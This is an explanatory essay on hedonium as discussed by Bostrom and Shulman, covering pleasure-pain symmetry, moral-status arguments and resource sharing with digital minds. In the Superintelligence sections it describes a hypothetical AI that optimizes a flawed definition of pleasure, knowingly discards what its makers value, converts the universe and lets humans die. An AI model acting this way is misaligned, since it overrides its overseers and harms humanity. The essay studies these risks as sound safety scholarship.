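# Hedonium in the Writing of Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman

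## What hedonium is and how an AI would make it

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Nobody has a design for it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did most to bring the idea into discussions of the far future. Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of technology, compared hedonium with its painful counterpart in a 2012 essay. Bostrom, a philosopher and then director of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to ask what would happen if someone built an extremely capable AI with pleasure as its goal. The two later wrote together about how humans should share resources with digital beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do.

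The idea of hedonium rests on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Philosophers often state hedonism first as a view about a single life. *Hedonism* (2015), an entry in a handbook on well-being, describes it roughly as the view that how well your life goes depends wholly on how you feel, and counts Epicurus, Bentham and Mill among its defenders. Most of its opponents, as Pummer (2017) points out, are pluralists who accept pleasure as one good but think there are others, such as knowledge or friendship.

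Hedonism by itself only ranks outcomes. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds a rule for action: an act is right only if no available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Anyone who accepts this rule has reason to ask which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure from a given supply of energy. A human body is probably a poor candidate, since it spends much of its energy on things other than feeling good.

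Hedonium is usually imagined as a computer. Computronium is matter organized in the best way for computation, and a digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Writers on hedonium mostly assume that such a mind could be conscious. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds could have a moral status at least equal to that of humans, which they regard as less controversial than claiming they could have a higher one. Some philosophers would reject even equal status. If no computer can feel anything, hedonium would have to be made of something else, perhaps nerve tissue, and most of what follows would not apply.

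The entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Shulman's essay with introducing the word. That may well be right, but the idea is older. By January 2011, contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, another online forum, distinguished "orgasmium", matter that feels the greatest possible bliss, from "utilitronium", matter optimized for its maker's utility whether or not it feels anything.

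### Pleasure per joule

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts from computers that could run emulations of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use. Such hardware would be hedonium if engineers optimized it to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium if they optimized it for pain. Let H be the number of units of pleasure, or "hedons", that hedonium yields per joule (or per computation), and D the number of units of pain, or "dolors", that dolorium yields. Shulman's default expectation, "by symmetry", was that H = D.

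The equation matters to hedonistic utilitarians because they subtract pain from pleasure. If a future civilization puts a fraction *f* of its energy into hedonium and the rest into dolorium, the balance per joule is *f*H − (1 − *f*)D, which is positive only if *f* is greater than D/(H + D). If H = D, *f* must be more than half. If a joule could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, so that D = 10H, hedonium would need more than ten elevenths of the energy, about 91 percent, for the balance to be positive. A small risk of dolorium would then weigh heavily against a large prospect of hedonium.

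Ordinary experience seems to count against the symmetry, since the worst pains appear much stronger than the best pleasures. Defenders of the symmetry attribute this difference to evolution. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a second, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much, so natural selection favored stronger pain. Engineers starting from scratch would have no such reason to make pain stronger than pleasure. In a 2022 reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding doubts that pleasure can match pain even in principle. If we are moved mainly by the wish to be rid of bothersome needs, there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

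Knutsson (2017) makes a different and more basic complaint. He argues that it is unclear whether comparing H and D means anything until someone says what a hedon is, not that the two differ. Suppose someone asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and calls the units "fearons" and "pridons". We cannot say how many joules a pridon takes, because nobody has said what would count as one pridon, or why it should match one fearon. Knutsson does not claim that the analogy is exact. He thinks pleasure and pain raise a similar problem, because we would need quantities of the two that we can add and subtract, and it is controversial whether they come in such quantities.

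A standard proposal for a unit of pleasure or pain is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that the subject can detect. We can imagine an experiment that measures it in people, but this is much harder to imagine for a fish, and harder still for optimized hardware. Knutsson adds that a machine built to maximize just noticeable differences might seem to us to have cheated, because it could produce an enormous number of them without feeling anything we would recognize as great joy or severe suffering.

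Shulman was aware that measurement "brings in definitional and normative premises". He thought the symmetry still held if one used data such as the choices agents make or the quantity of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson asks how such data could support the symmetry. To compare the neurons behind a given amount of pleasure with those behind the same amount of pain, one must already know when the amounts are the same. If the choices are those that humans and animals make now, Shulman does not explain how they bear on hardware that no one has built.

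Knutsson also points out that H and D are rates based on total pleasure and pain. Hardware could reach the same total with a few intense pleasures or many mild ones, so H could equal D even if pain can become far more intense than pleasure. The rates also exclude the cost of developing and building the hardware, and dolorium might be easier to build than hedonium even if it ran no more efficiently.

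*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, by Ole Martin Moen, offers a possible answer to part of this. It defends "dimensionalism", the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one hedonic dimension along which experiences vary. If so, the comparison with fear and pride is unfair, because those two are not opposite sides of one dimension. But a single dimension does not by itself provide a unit of measurement. People could put days in order from coldest to hottest before they had thermometers, but they could not work out from the order alone how many cool days equal a hot one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* also lists as an open question whether talk of felt intensity refers to a single dimension at all.

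Knutsson has the stronger argument about H = D, which is a guess about a ratio between quantities that no one has defined. His objection also applies to the definition of hedonium, though he doesn't take it that far. "The most pleasure per unit of resources" requires a measure of pleasure, even if pain is ignored. Someone who counts just noticeable differences and someone who weighs intensity may identify quite different configurations of matter as hedonium.

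### The AI in *Superintelligence*

An AI that set out to make hedonium would act on whichever measure its programmers had given it. Bostrom (2014) brings up hedonium in *Superintelligence* while discussing "direct specification", the plan of making a powerful AI safe by writing the right rules or goal into it. He considers a goal that looks simple, which is to maximize the expected balance of pleasure over pain in the world. To put that into code, a programmer would have to specify how to recognize pleasure and pain. This might mean solving long-standing problems in the philosophy of mind well enough to state the answer in ordinary language and then translate it into a programming language. Bostrom warns that a small error at either stage could be catastrophic.

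Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is hedonism. It would want to cover the universe with hedonium. (Later in the book, he discusses whether morality would demand the same.) The AI might first turn matter into computronium and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Initially, these minds could be much like ours. But a mind like ours takes a lot of computation, so to get as much pleasure as possible, the AI would leave out every faculty that its definition of pleasure does not require and take every computational shortcut that the definition permits.

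Bostrom describes several shortcuts an AI might take. It might simulate only reward circuitry, the parts of a brain that respond to things as good, and leave out memory, perception, language and executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). It might simulate that circuitry coarsely, without the lower-level processes in the neurons. It could store the results of recurring computations in a table and look them up instead of repeating the work. It could also have many minds share most of their underlying machinery. These shortcuts might greatly increase the pleasure produced from a given amount of resources, but Bostrom remarks that it is unclear how desirable that would be.

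Bostrom's main worry is that the definition might be wrong. If so, the AI could discard something that is inessential by its criterion but essential by ours. It would then fill the universe with unconscious, worthless computation, which he compares to a smiley-face sticker photocopied trillions of times and pasted across the galaxies.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the programmers studied happy people, found that a certain pattern of activity in the reward circuitry accompanied every report of joy, and defined one unit of pleasure as one second of that pattern. Simulating a whole person in bliss takes 100 joules per second. The AI has 1,000 joules to use, and it takes Bostrom's energy-saving steps one at a time. The last three columns give the true amount of pleasure under three different assumptions about what pleasure requires.

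| What the AI runs | Joules per unit | Units by the AI's count | If pleasure needs a few seconds of memory | If pleasure needs fine neural detail | If minds on shared machinery are really one mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole mind | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward circuitry only | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, simulated coarsely | 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The same, with stored answers | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
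| Ten minds on one set of machinery | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

By the AI's count, every step is an improvement, and the total rises a thousandfold. But if pleasure needs a little memory, the first saving eliminated all the pleasure. The last column shows a milder error, in which the pleasure is real but the AI overcounts it by a factor of ten. A wrong definition can therefore still produce real pleasure, but the AI cannot tell from its own score which kind of error its definition contains.

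The programmers' definition was plausible. The pattern, the memory and the joy always occurred together in the people they studied, so they could not have learned from those people which of the three mattered. The AI separates them because doing so saves energy. Producing anything the definition omits would use energy without serving the AI's goal, so the AI first drops whatever the programmers forgot. A slight mistake in the definition can therefore lose everything of value instead of a little. The AI's intelligence does not prevent this. It might understand perfectly well that its creations feel nothing and that its makers would be appalled, but its goal is to produce what meets the definition.

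The example doesn't show how likely such a mistake is. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes from 2014 for an online reading group on the book, makes a fair point against arguing from cases like these. Galaxies full of fake smiles show only that a few people who spent a small part of their time on the problem did not find a watertight specification. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better. The notes also present the opposing thesis that value is "fragile", so that a specification with one error is worth about as much as a phone number with one wrong digit, but they add that how far this is true is controversial. For pleasure in particular, there is some reason to side with Bostrom, because more researchers help most when they can check their answers, and there is no agreed test for whether a stripped-down simulation feels anything.

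Bostrom prefers a less direct approach, in which the programmers specify a process for working out what to value (for instance, finding out what we would want after long reflection) and the AI adopts the result. The question of what pleasure is would still need an answer, but the AI would be better able to find it than the programmers.

### Whether so little could feel anything

Bostrom does not say which of the cuts would be fatal. In 2015 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong published an argument that would rule out most of them. *Hedonium's semantic problem* begins with a very crude form of hedonium, a program that keeps a counter labelled "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would become a program for ultimate misery. Since a change in the meanings of words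 cannot turn bliss into agony, Armstrong concludes that the program was only ever labelled as happy.

Armstrong thinks the program lacks grounding, meaning that its symbols do not correspond to anything. His example is Napoleon at Waterloo, whose brain has symbols for armies and battles that match real ones and help him make predictions. A brain that formed by chance in empty space could go through exactly the same steps, but its symbols would match nothing around it. Armstrong thinks that this brain has no real understanding, but that a simulated Napoleon in a virtual world could.

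Armstrong proposes three ways to check that a program's happiness is grounded. The program should be able to make decent predictions. Its symbols should be related in a structure so rich that only one sensible reading of them is possible. Its concepts should show the right features without the programmers having put each one in by hand. Hedonium that passes these checks has to be much bigger. If the blissful experience builds on a happy memory, the program has to form, retrieve and use memories every time it runs, because a pointer to an idle memory module is just another ungrounded label. If the experience includes expecting things to get better, the program has to be capable of surprise, and an expectation that comes out the same way in trillions of identical runs is hardly an expectation any more. Armstrong says that meeting all these requirements produces varied agents who interact with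 a world and happen to be extremely happy. He would probably not object to those, though he doubts that "hedonium" is still the best name for them.

Readers on LessWrong reasonably objected that Armstrong had explained what it takes to mean something, which may not be what it takes to feel something. Theories of consciousness set other conditions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, requires that a representation be available to the whole system and that the subject experience it as happening now, as part of a world. But such conditions would only limit how densely one could pack pleasure into matter, and an animal might meet them as well as a person does. Armstrong maintained that the minimum lies above the human level, because a mind also needs a sufficiently complex environment to interact with.

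The other objection was that one could fill the universe with human brains and stimulate their pleasure centers directly. This would presumably produce real pleasure with very little else, so why should pleasure on a computer require a rich life? The reply was to ask in what sense these would still be people, if they never used their memories and a surgeon could remove most of their faculties without changing anything. They may not be people in any sense, but the objection only requires that they feel pleasure.

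I think the objectors need a fuller answer than Armstrong gives. A newborn baby has almost no grounded concepts but can plainly be in pain. Armstrong's argument works well against hedonium that consists of thoughts about being happy, but it is much weaker if pleasure is a feeling that an animal can have without thinking about it.

A proposal on the EA Forum urges people to start trying to build hedonium. It rests on illusionism, a view of consciousness associated with the philosopher Keith Frankish. Illusionists accept that a burned finger hurts, but they think the hurting is a brain state, described by what it does, rather than something private and indescribable that the brain state produces. The proposal compares those who disagree to a nineteenth-century biologist who hears an account of metabolism and reproduction and then asks which of them generates life. If illusionism is right, we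 can in principle know whether a system feels pleasure. Researchers would need to find out what happens in a brain when someone judges that something feels good, and then build a simple system in which the same thing happens.

The proposal comes from a writer who is not a hedonistic utilitarian and claims only that happiness is good, other things being equal, so we should make it if we can do so with few resources and without sacrificing much else. The writer puts the probability of illusionism at about 60 percent. People who reject illusionism argue that consciousness is unlike life, and to them the project would amount to assembling the outward correlates of joy and hoping that something is conscious. The writer also raises the practical objection that neuroscience is nowhere near explaining pleasure in the necessary detail, so we might as well wait until advanced AI has improved the tools.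 The writer replies that decisions about the welfare of AI systems will come before then, and that even rough guesses about the mechanisms would inform those decisions.

Illusionism would not remove the danger Bostrom describes either. Pain makes people curse and pleasure makes them laugh, but presumably these reactions are not what make pain bad and pleasure good. An illusionist still has to decide which of pleasure's many effects matter, and the proposal's author has doubts about whether anyone can derive that from the facts about brains. An AI that chose the wrong effects would produce something that has a reaction like laughter but nothing else we care about in pleasure.

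## What hedonistic morality would demand of the universe

Programmers who don't know what pleasure is, or whether it is all that matters, might leave both questions to the AI and tell it to do what is morally right. Bostrom discusses this proposal later in *Superintelligence* and calls it "moral rightness". He compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if, among other things, we knew more and were more the people we wish we were.

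An AI that aims at what is morally right would avoid two problems with following humanity's extrapolated wishes. Nobody would have to decide whose wishes count or how far they must agree before the AI acts, and the AI would not do something odious just because our wishes were still odious after extrapolation. Its programmers would not need a theory of ethics, because the AI could learn what people mean by "morally right" as it learns the rest of language, and then work out which acts fit the description. If it found no moral facts, it could fall back on those extrapolated wishes or shut itself down.

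Bostrom's more basic worry is that the AI might succeed. If hedonistic utilitarianism (he calls it "hedonistic consequentialism") is true and the AI knows it, the right act might be to turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium. Humans would probably die, because our brains are an inefficient source of pleasure. Our lost happiness would count against the plan, but the matter and energy that keep us alive would produce more happiness as hedonium. We would also lose the far longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could give us.

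Bostrom then tries a weaker instruction, "moral permissibility". The AI considers only acts that are not wrong, and among those it takes one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, our preferences can decide among many acts. But hedonistic utilitarianism permits only the best available act, so our preferences could only break ties. Suppose the AI has three options, worth 100, 99 and 5 units of pleasure, and humanity would prefer the one worth 99. A theory that requires at least 50 units would permit that option, but hedonistic utilitarianism permits only the one worth 100.

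The instruction also tells the AI to shut down if we acted wrongly in creating it. This probably wouldn't save us, because a hedonistic utilitarian would hardly fault programmers whose AI filled the universe with pleasure. A very strict one might object that launching the AI a week earlier would have produced even more pleasure, so the programmers acted wrongly and the AI must shut down. Bostrom does not discuss this loophole, and it would be rash to rely on it.

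Bostrom assumes hedonism for the sake of argument, to show what we could lose by instructing an AI to be moral. In a survey he cites, only 23.6 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are hedonists. He also notes that the AI's actions would depend on how probable it found each ethical theory.

Hedonistic utilitarianism might even demand an empty universe. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the Gothenburg mathematician Olle Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. The best possible balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate everything that can feel. Häggström acknowledges that most people report being happy, but he suspects that evolution could have deluded us about this. His suspicion applies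 less to hedonium, because engineers would design it from scratch.

Häggström later considered whether an AI might act on morality without anyone telling it to. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he gives three conditions for this: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He doubts that all three hold. If they do, and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, building any superintelligence would doom us, whatever goal its programmers chose. Otherwise, the programmers may be free to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

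### One galaxy in a hundred billion

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would turn almost everything into hedonium but leave a reserve, "say the Milky Way", for us. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure. In ours, humans and animals could thrive for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this outcome, which he describes as nearly as good "in fractional terms" as converting everything.

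One galaxy in a hundred billion is only 0.000000001 percent. Someone with a hundred billion dollars who gave away all but one dollar would keep the same share.

The absolute loss looks very different. Bostrom's figures for what the accessible universe could support give a rough idea of its size. He estimates that probes traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. A computer that captured most of a star's energy could perform about 10^47 operations per second, and a typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds. Multiplying the three figures gives about 10^85 operations. Emulating a human brain for a hundred years might take 10^27 operations, so the total would be enough for at least 10^58 human lives. One galaxy's share, at one part in 10^11 of the total, is 10^47 lives.

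The figure of a hundred billion galaxies is probably too high, though. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe at about 170 billion, but the expansion of space has already carried most of them beyond our reach. Light sent today could travel only about a third of the way to the edge. A sphere of that radius has about 4 percent of the volume and contains some six billion bright galaxies. Bostrom's count of reachable stars implies even fewer, about a billion galaxies if each has a couple of hundred billion stars. On that count the reserve's share would be one part in 10^9, or 10^49 lives.

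Other estimates are lower. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a conservative figure of 10^45 lives for a Milky Way full of digital people. Without digital people, their figure is 10^36.

These last two numbers matter because the reserve's inhabitants would be happy, and a hedonistic utilitarian would subtract their happiness from the loss. The loss would be greatest if they lived much as we do, as biological humans on planets, because they would then enjoy about a billionth of the happiness that digital people could have had there. If they became digital people, they would enjoy much more, but still less than hedonium would provide.

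### Häggström's objection

Häggström asks how anyone could choose the reserve and still claim to put great weight on morality. He imagines Bostrom doing the final programming and choosing between a world that is all hedonium and one that is all hedonium except for the Milky Way. Everything outside the Milky Way is the same in both worlds, so it cannot be relevant to the choice. Bostrom is therefore choosing between, say, 10^24 beings who thrive in the Milky Way and 10^45 who are even happier. Häggström thinks choosing the smaller number would be far worse than any other immoral act ever carried out on our planet. In a footnote, he compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because over seven billion other people are still alive.

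He is right under hedonistic utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts suffering without dividing the result by the size of the universe. If astronomers discovered that the AI could reach ten times as many galaxies as they had thought, the reserve's share of the whole would fall to a tenth of what it was, but the same number of beings would miss out on existence because of it.

Fractions are properly used in ethics to compare options. Greaves and MacAskill call an option "near-best" if it provides nearly all of the greatest available benefit, and the reserve is extremely close to the best by that test. But they also note that a benefit can be a small fraction of what is available and still be large in absolute terms.

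Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but he doesn't know what he would do and admits that he too might be seduced by the argument from fractions. He objects only to calling this preference consistent with giving morality great weight. In his 2021 paper, he still finds the compromise "astonishing".

### What can be said for the reserve

Bostrom admits that someone who prefers the reserve does not give morality absolute priority or, in his terms, has no "lexically dominant" preference for acting permissibly. With such a preference, the slightest moral gain would outweigh any personal loss. He claims only that morality can have great weight for someone who would keep the Milky Way.

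That claim depends on how we measure the moral loss. If we count beings, using Häggström's figures, anyone who chooses 10^24 beings over 10^45 must treat each inhabitant of the reserve as worth at least 10^21 others, which is hard to reconcile with giving morality great weight. If we instead measure the share of the attainable good that is lost, the loss is one part in 10^11, and a person could care about morality a million times as much as about human survival and still choose the reserve. Bostrom needs the fractional measure, but he does not argue for it.

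One could also argue, though he doesn't, that we usually judge how much people care about morality by everything they give up, not just by the last thing they keep. Häggström's example offers only two worlds, so the person who chooses the reserve looks selfish. If we add a third world, in which humanity keeps every galaxy, the same person looks extraordinarily generous. This seems a fair point about their character, but it doesn't make keeping the last galaxy any less wrong on the hedonistic theory. Giving away a fortune would not excuse a donor who then refused to press a button that would save a billion lives.

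Another defense appears in the online reading group discussion of these pages that Grace (2015) opened with *Superintelligence 24*. One participant, "mildly shocked" by Häggström's objection, pointed out that we might still be uncertain about morality after the AI had thought about it at length. Doubt about hedonism is a good reason to keep some galaxies out of hedonium, but in the example hedonism is true and the AI knows it. Such doubt may also justify a much larger reserve than Bostrom's. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that hedonium is worthless and civilizations are valuable has no obvious reason to reserve only one galaxy, unless further galaxies of civilization would add very little value.

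The same participant suggested that the universe may be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of pleasure might make no moral difference. Another reader asked whether any finite action would then matter. It is hard to see how one would, and since the same reasoning would make murder harmless, it is not much use as a defense of the reserve.

Bostrom has a better reply, although he offers it as a separate point about which proposal to promote. The morally best plan may have no chance if it requires too much of people, so even on purely moral grounds it could be better to promote a plan that is nearly as good and more likely to succeed. He adds that this need not be deceptive, because one can campaign for the compromise while openly saying that the ideal would be better.

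Some invented probabilities show how strong this reply is. Suppose a campaign for all hedonium has a 10 percent chance of success, and a campaign for hedonium with a reserve has an 11 percent chance. Count a successful all-hedonium plan as worth 10^58 happy lives, and failure as worth nothing. The extra percentage point adds 10^56 lives in expectation, while leaving out the Milky Way subtracts only about 10^46. The reserve's small size matters here because giving up a tiny fraction of the value can raise the chance of success by a proportionally much larger amount. A strict hedonistic utilitarian should accept the reserve on these terms. The reply doesn't answer Häggström's own example, however, because his programmer needs nobody's consent.

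It is unclear whether a reserve would win people over. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* describes a similar plan and predicts that most people who refuse to become pure bliss would probably not mind if lifeless matter elsewhere, such as a rock on the far side of the moon, were converted. But a participant in Grace's discussion noted that some moral views cannot be satisfied by giving each its own galaxy. If people in the reserve chose lives of noble struggle that contained more suffering than happiness, those who care only about preventing suffering would object, however far away the reserve was.

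## Digital minds with stronger claims to resources than humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* deals with beings that could have their own claims to resources, because they would already exist and could benefit from energy and materials far more than humans do. Hedonium would exist only if someone chose to make it, so it has no claim to the Milky Way or anything else beforehand. Draft 1.8 of the paper, from 2020, never uses the word "hedonium". Most of the minds it describes could think, want things and perhaps vote.

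Shulman and Bostrom start from the "utility monster", which Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more utility from others' sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be sacrificed to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but a large enough population could have the same effect, and there is no conceptual limit to a population's size.

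Shulman and Bostrom think "monster" is an insulting name for a being with an extraordinarily good life, and they replace it with two terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and a super-patient has higher moral status than a human. Suppose two beings have headaches and we have one pill. If the pill would relieve a thousand times as much pain in one being, that being has a super-beneficiary's kind of claim to it. If the pain is equally bad for both but matters more in one because of its moral status, that being has a super-patient's kind of claim.

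Some philosophers deny that any being could have a higher moral status than humans. But *The perils of post persons* points out that if moral status depends on a being's interests, beings with more or stronger interests than ours could well have a higher status. Shulman and Bostrom mostly avoid this dispute, since super-beneficiaries would cause trouble even if their status were only equal to ours.

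### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could do better than humans. They could reproduce quickly by copying themselves, need fewer resources to stay alive, and run faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They could spend more of their time in pleasure (hedonic skew) or feel more intense pleasures (hedonic range). Their preferences could be stronger, or take fewer resources to satisfy. They could have more of the goods that some philosophers list as parts of a good life, such as knowledge and friendship. They could also be a more efficient size (mind scale). The differences might be large. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

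Of the ways a digital mind could have a stronger claim to resources than a human, hedonic skew, hedonic range and mind scale come closest to hedonium. Evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, so our pleasures are limited. We enjoy food less when we are full, only a few people can enjoy the highest status, and we get bored with most things we like. Designers of digital minds could loosen these limits. The same might be possible for humans, but it could take brain surgery or elaborate drugs, and a drastic change might destroy the person it was meant to help. Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. Such a mind would be rather like hedonium, though a hedonist could still count it as a super-beneficiary.

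The argument for a wider hedonic range is the evolutionary one that defenders of H = D use. If pain is stronger only because strong pain helped animals survive and reproduce more than strong pleasure did, engineers might be able to make pleasures as strong as the worst torments. The argument doesn't show whether any feeling could be stronger than that, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest this only as a possibility. They say a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain more of a feeling, which is their reply to the objection that a feeling is already as intense as it can be once it takes up all of a mind's attention.

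Mathers doubts that the limit differs between minds. It is hard to compare the intensity of two people's pleasures, and one way of doing so gives every mind the same maximum. A reader objected that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as her best pleasure, while another's is 40 times as intense. If we treat their best pleasures as equal, their worst pains cannot be equal too. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of his proposal. The reader also suggested copying a human brain and altering the copy in small steps, each making its experiences more intense, which might allow us to compare the first mind with the last.

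Whether a fixed budget produces more welfare when spent on one large mind or many small ones depends on how welfare grows with cost. Let *w*(*c*) be the welfare of a mind that costs *c*. A budget *B* pays for *B*/*c* such minds, so total welfare is *B* × *w*(*c*)/*c*. If welfare grows more slowly than cost, small minds produce more welfare for the same money. For example, if *w* is the square root of *c*, a budget of 10,000 buys either one large mind with 100 units of welfare or 10,000 minds of cost 1 with one unit each. If *w* is the square of *c*, the large mind has 100 million units and the small ones still have 10,000 in total.

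Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare per unit of resources peaked at our size. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence, unless the concept of well-being is itself modeled on humans. Even then, much of what our brains contain would add little to well-being. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people. The AI in *Superintelligence* takes its shortcuts for the same reason. However, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, which would rule out the very smallest minds.

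### Super-beneficiaries without hedonism

Rejecting hedonism does not rule out super-beneficiaries. If well-being is getting what you want, programmers could create a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, which there already are. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a pointless wish adds to well-being. But a digital mind could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and get close equivalents in virtual reality using few resources.

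Unusually strong preferences might also give digital minds a stronger claim to resources, but this is less certain. Standard utility theory assigns numbers to what an agent wants, but multiplying all the numbers by ten would not change any of the agent's choices. The numbers therefore don't measure how strongly one agent wants something compared with another.

According to "objective list" theories, certain things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them. Digital minds might maintain more and deeper friendships than we can, pursue more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and never do anything wrong. Mathers objects that a mind built to maximize one good might have little of the others, and a good life may need a balance. This seems to be an objection to designing such minds badly, since designers could aim for balance instead.

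His more serious objection is to the first path, rapid reproduction. A super-beneficiary is a single being that is good at turning resources into well-being. A billion copies of an ordinary mind are not super-beneficiaries, however much well-being they have in total, and they might use as much energy per unit of well-being as humans do. He is right that this path does not belong on the list, at least unless the copies also need fewer resources to live. The paper's abstract does distinguish the two cases, and its main argument still holds, because a large group of minds can together have overwhelming claims to resources even if no single member does.

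A million digital minds that each need a little energy to stay alive may have claims that are harder to dismiss than the claim of one being that says it would gain as much as a million people. A skeptic can doubt that one being could gain that much, or that its gains should count in full, but to refuse the million minds, the skeptic has to turn down a million ordinary claims.

### Creating them and sharing with them

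Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether we should create super-beneficiaries from what we would owe to any that exist. On many views that value new happy lives, failing to create them would be a catastrophe. But once they existed, we might have to give up nearly everything for them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued on similar grounds in 2010 that humans have reason not to create "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being. A couple might likewise decide not to have a child because they know how much they would owe it.

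Agar's conclusion is easier to accept if we have no duty to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that if we had duties only to people who already exist, we would have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that one can think it neutral to create happy people without believing that we have duties only to existing people. Some philosophers see no duty to create happy minds but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. Some of them add that the future as a whole must not be worse than nothing, which could require a great many happy minds to offset the miserable ones.

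These disagreements matter much less once the digital minds exist. A simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity die out if we were no longer useful. Under other theories, people could keep what they own, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that widely accepted principles would still create difficulties for humans. Their example is a universal basic income, funded by taxes to offset jobs lost to AI.

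Suppose a society has 200,000 units a year to spend on a basic income and 1,000 people who each need 100 units to live. An equal split gives each person 200 units. Someone then runs 99,000 digital minds, which need 1 unit each. An equal split now gives everyone 2 units, which is twice what a digital mind needs and a fiftieth of what a human needs. If the government instead spends the money to support as many lives as possible, it will fund the digital minds first, because 100 units can support either one human or a hundred digital minds.

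Mathers points out that many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. The government could likewise pay according to need. In the example this would cost 199,000 units, which the society can just afford. But if the number of digital minds doubles, the cost rises to 298,000, so paying by need works only while someone limits the copying.

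Shulman and Bostrom think limits on reproduction need not discriminate against digital minds. If humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, we would probably restrict that too, perhaps by making parents set aside money for each child's needs. Elections would also need protection, because anyone rich enough could create enough digital voters to win. People who copied themselves might have to share their votes with the copies.

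A simpler solution would be to favor humans openly, as states favor their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this because people have defended racial oppression and the abuse of animals in similar terms. We could instead favor those who share our social lives, but this might not favor humans, because a digital colleague could be closer to us than a stranger on the other side of the world.

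### A bargain over resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. In the table, each side's favorite policy scores 100. The table's figures for C come from Shulman and Bostrom, and its zeros are simplifications.

| Policy | Score by total well-being | Score by ordinary human interests |
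|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | About 0 | 100 |
| B: all to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| An even chance of A or B | About 50 | 50 |
| C: 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries | About 99.99 | 90 or more |

Both sides should prefer C to an even gamble between A and B. Humans should hold out for A only if their chance of getting it is above 90 percent, and utilitarians should hold out for B only if theirs is above 99.99 percent. At most one side could have such good odds. This makes C easier to defend than the Milky Way reserve, an earlier form of the compromise. In Häggström's example, the programmer could have had all hedonium for certain, and so had less reason to compromise. C also gives humans a share ten million times as large as the reserve did, which was one galaxy in a hundred billion.

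Mathers notes that the paper doesn't explain the 90 percent figure. Presumably the idea is that extra wealth helps people less and less. Suppose every tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount to human well-being. Going from our present energy use to the full output of the stars that Bostrom counts as reachable would take about 34 such increases. Policy C would take away four of them and leave about 88 percent of the gain, so the figure is reasonable on that assumption. The figure is much too high for anyone who wants there to be as many humans as possible, because 0.01 percent of the resources would support only 0.01 percent as many people.

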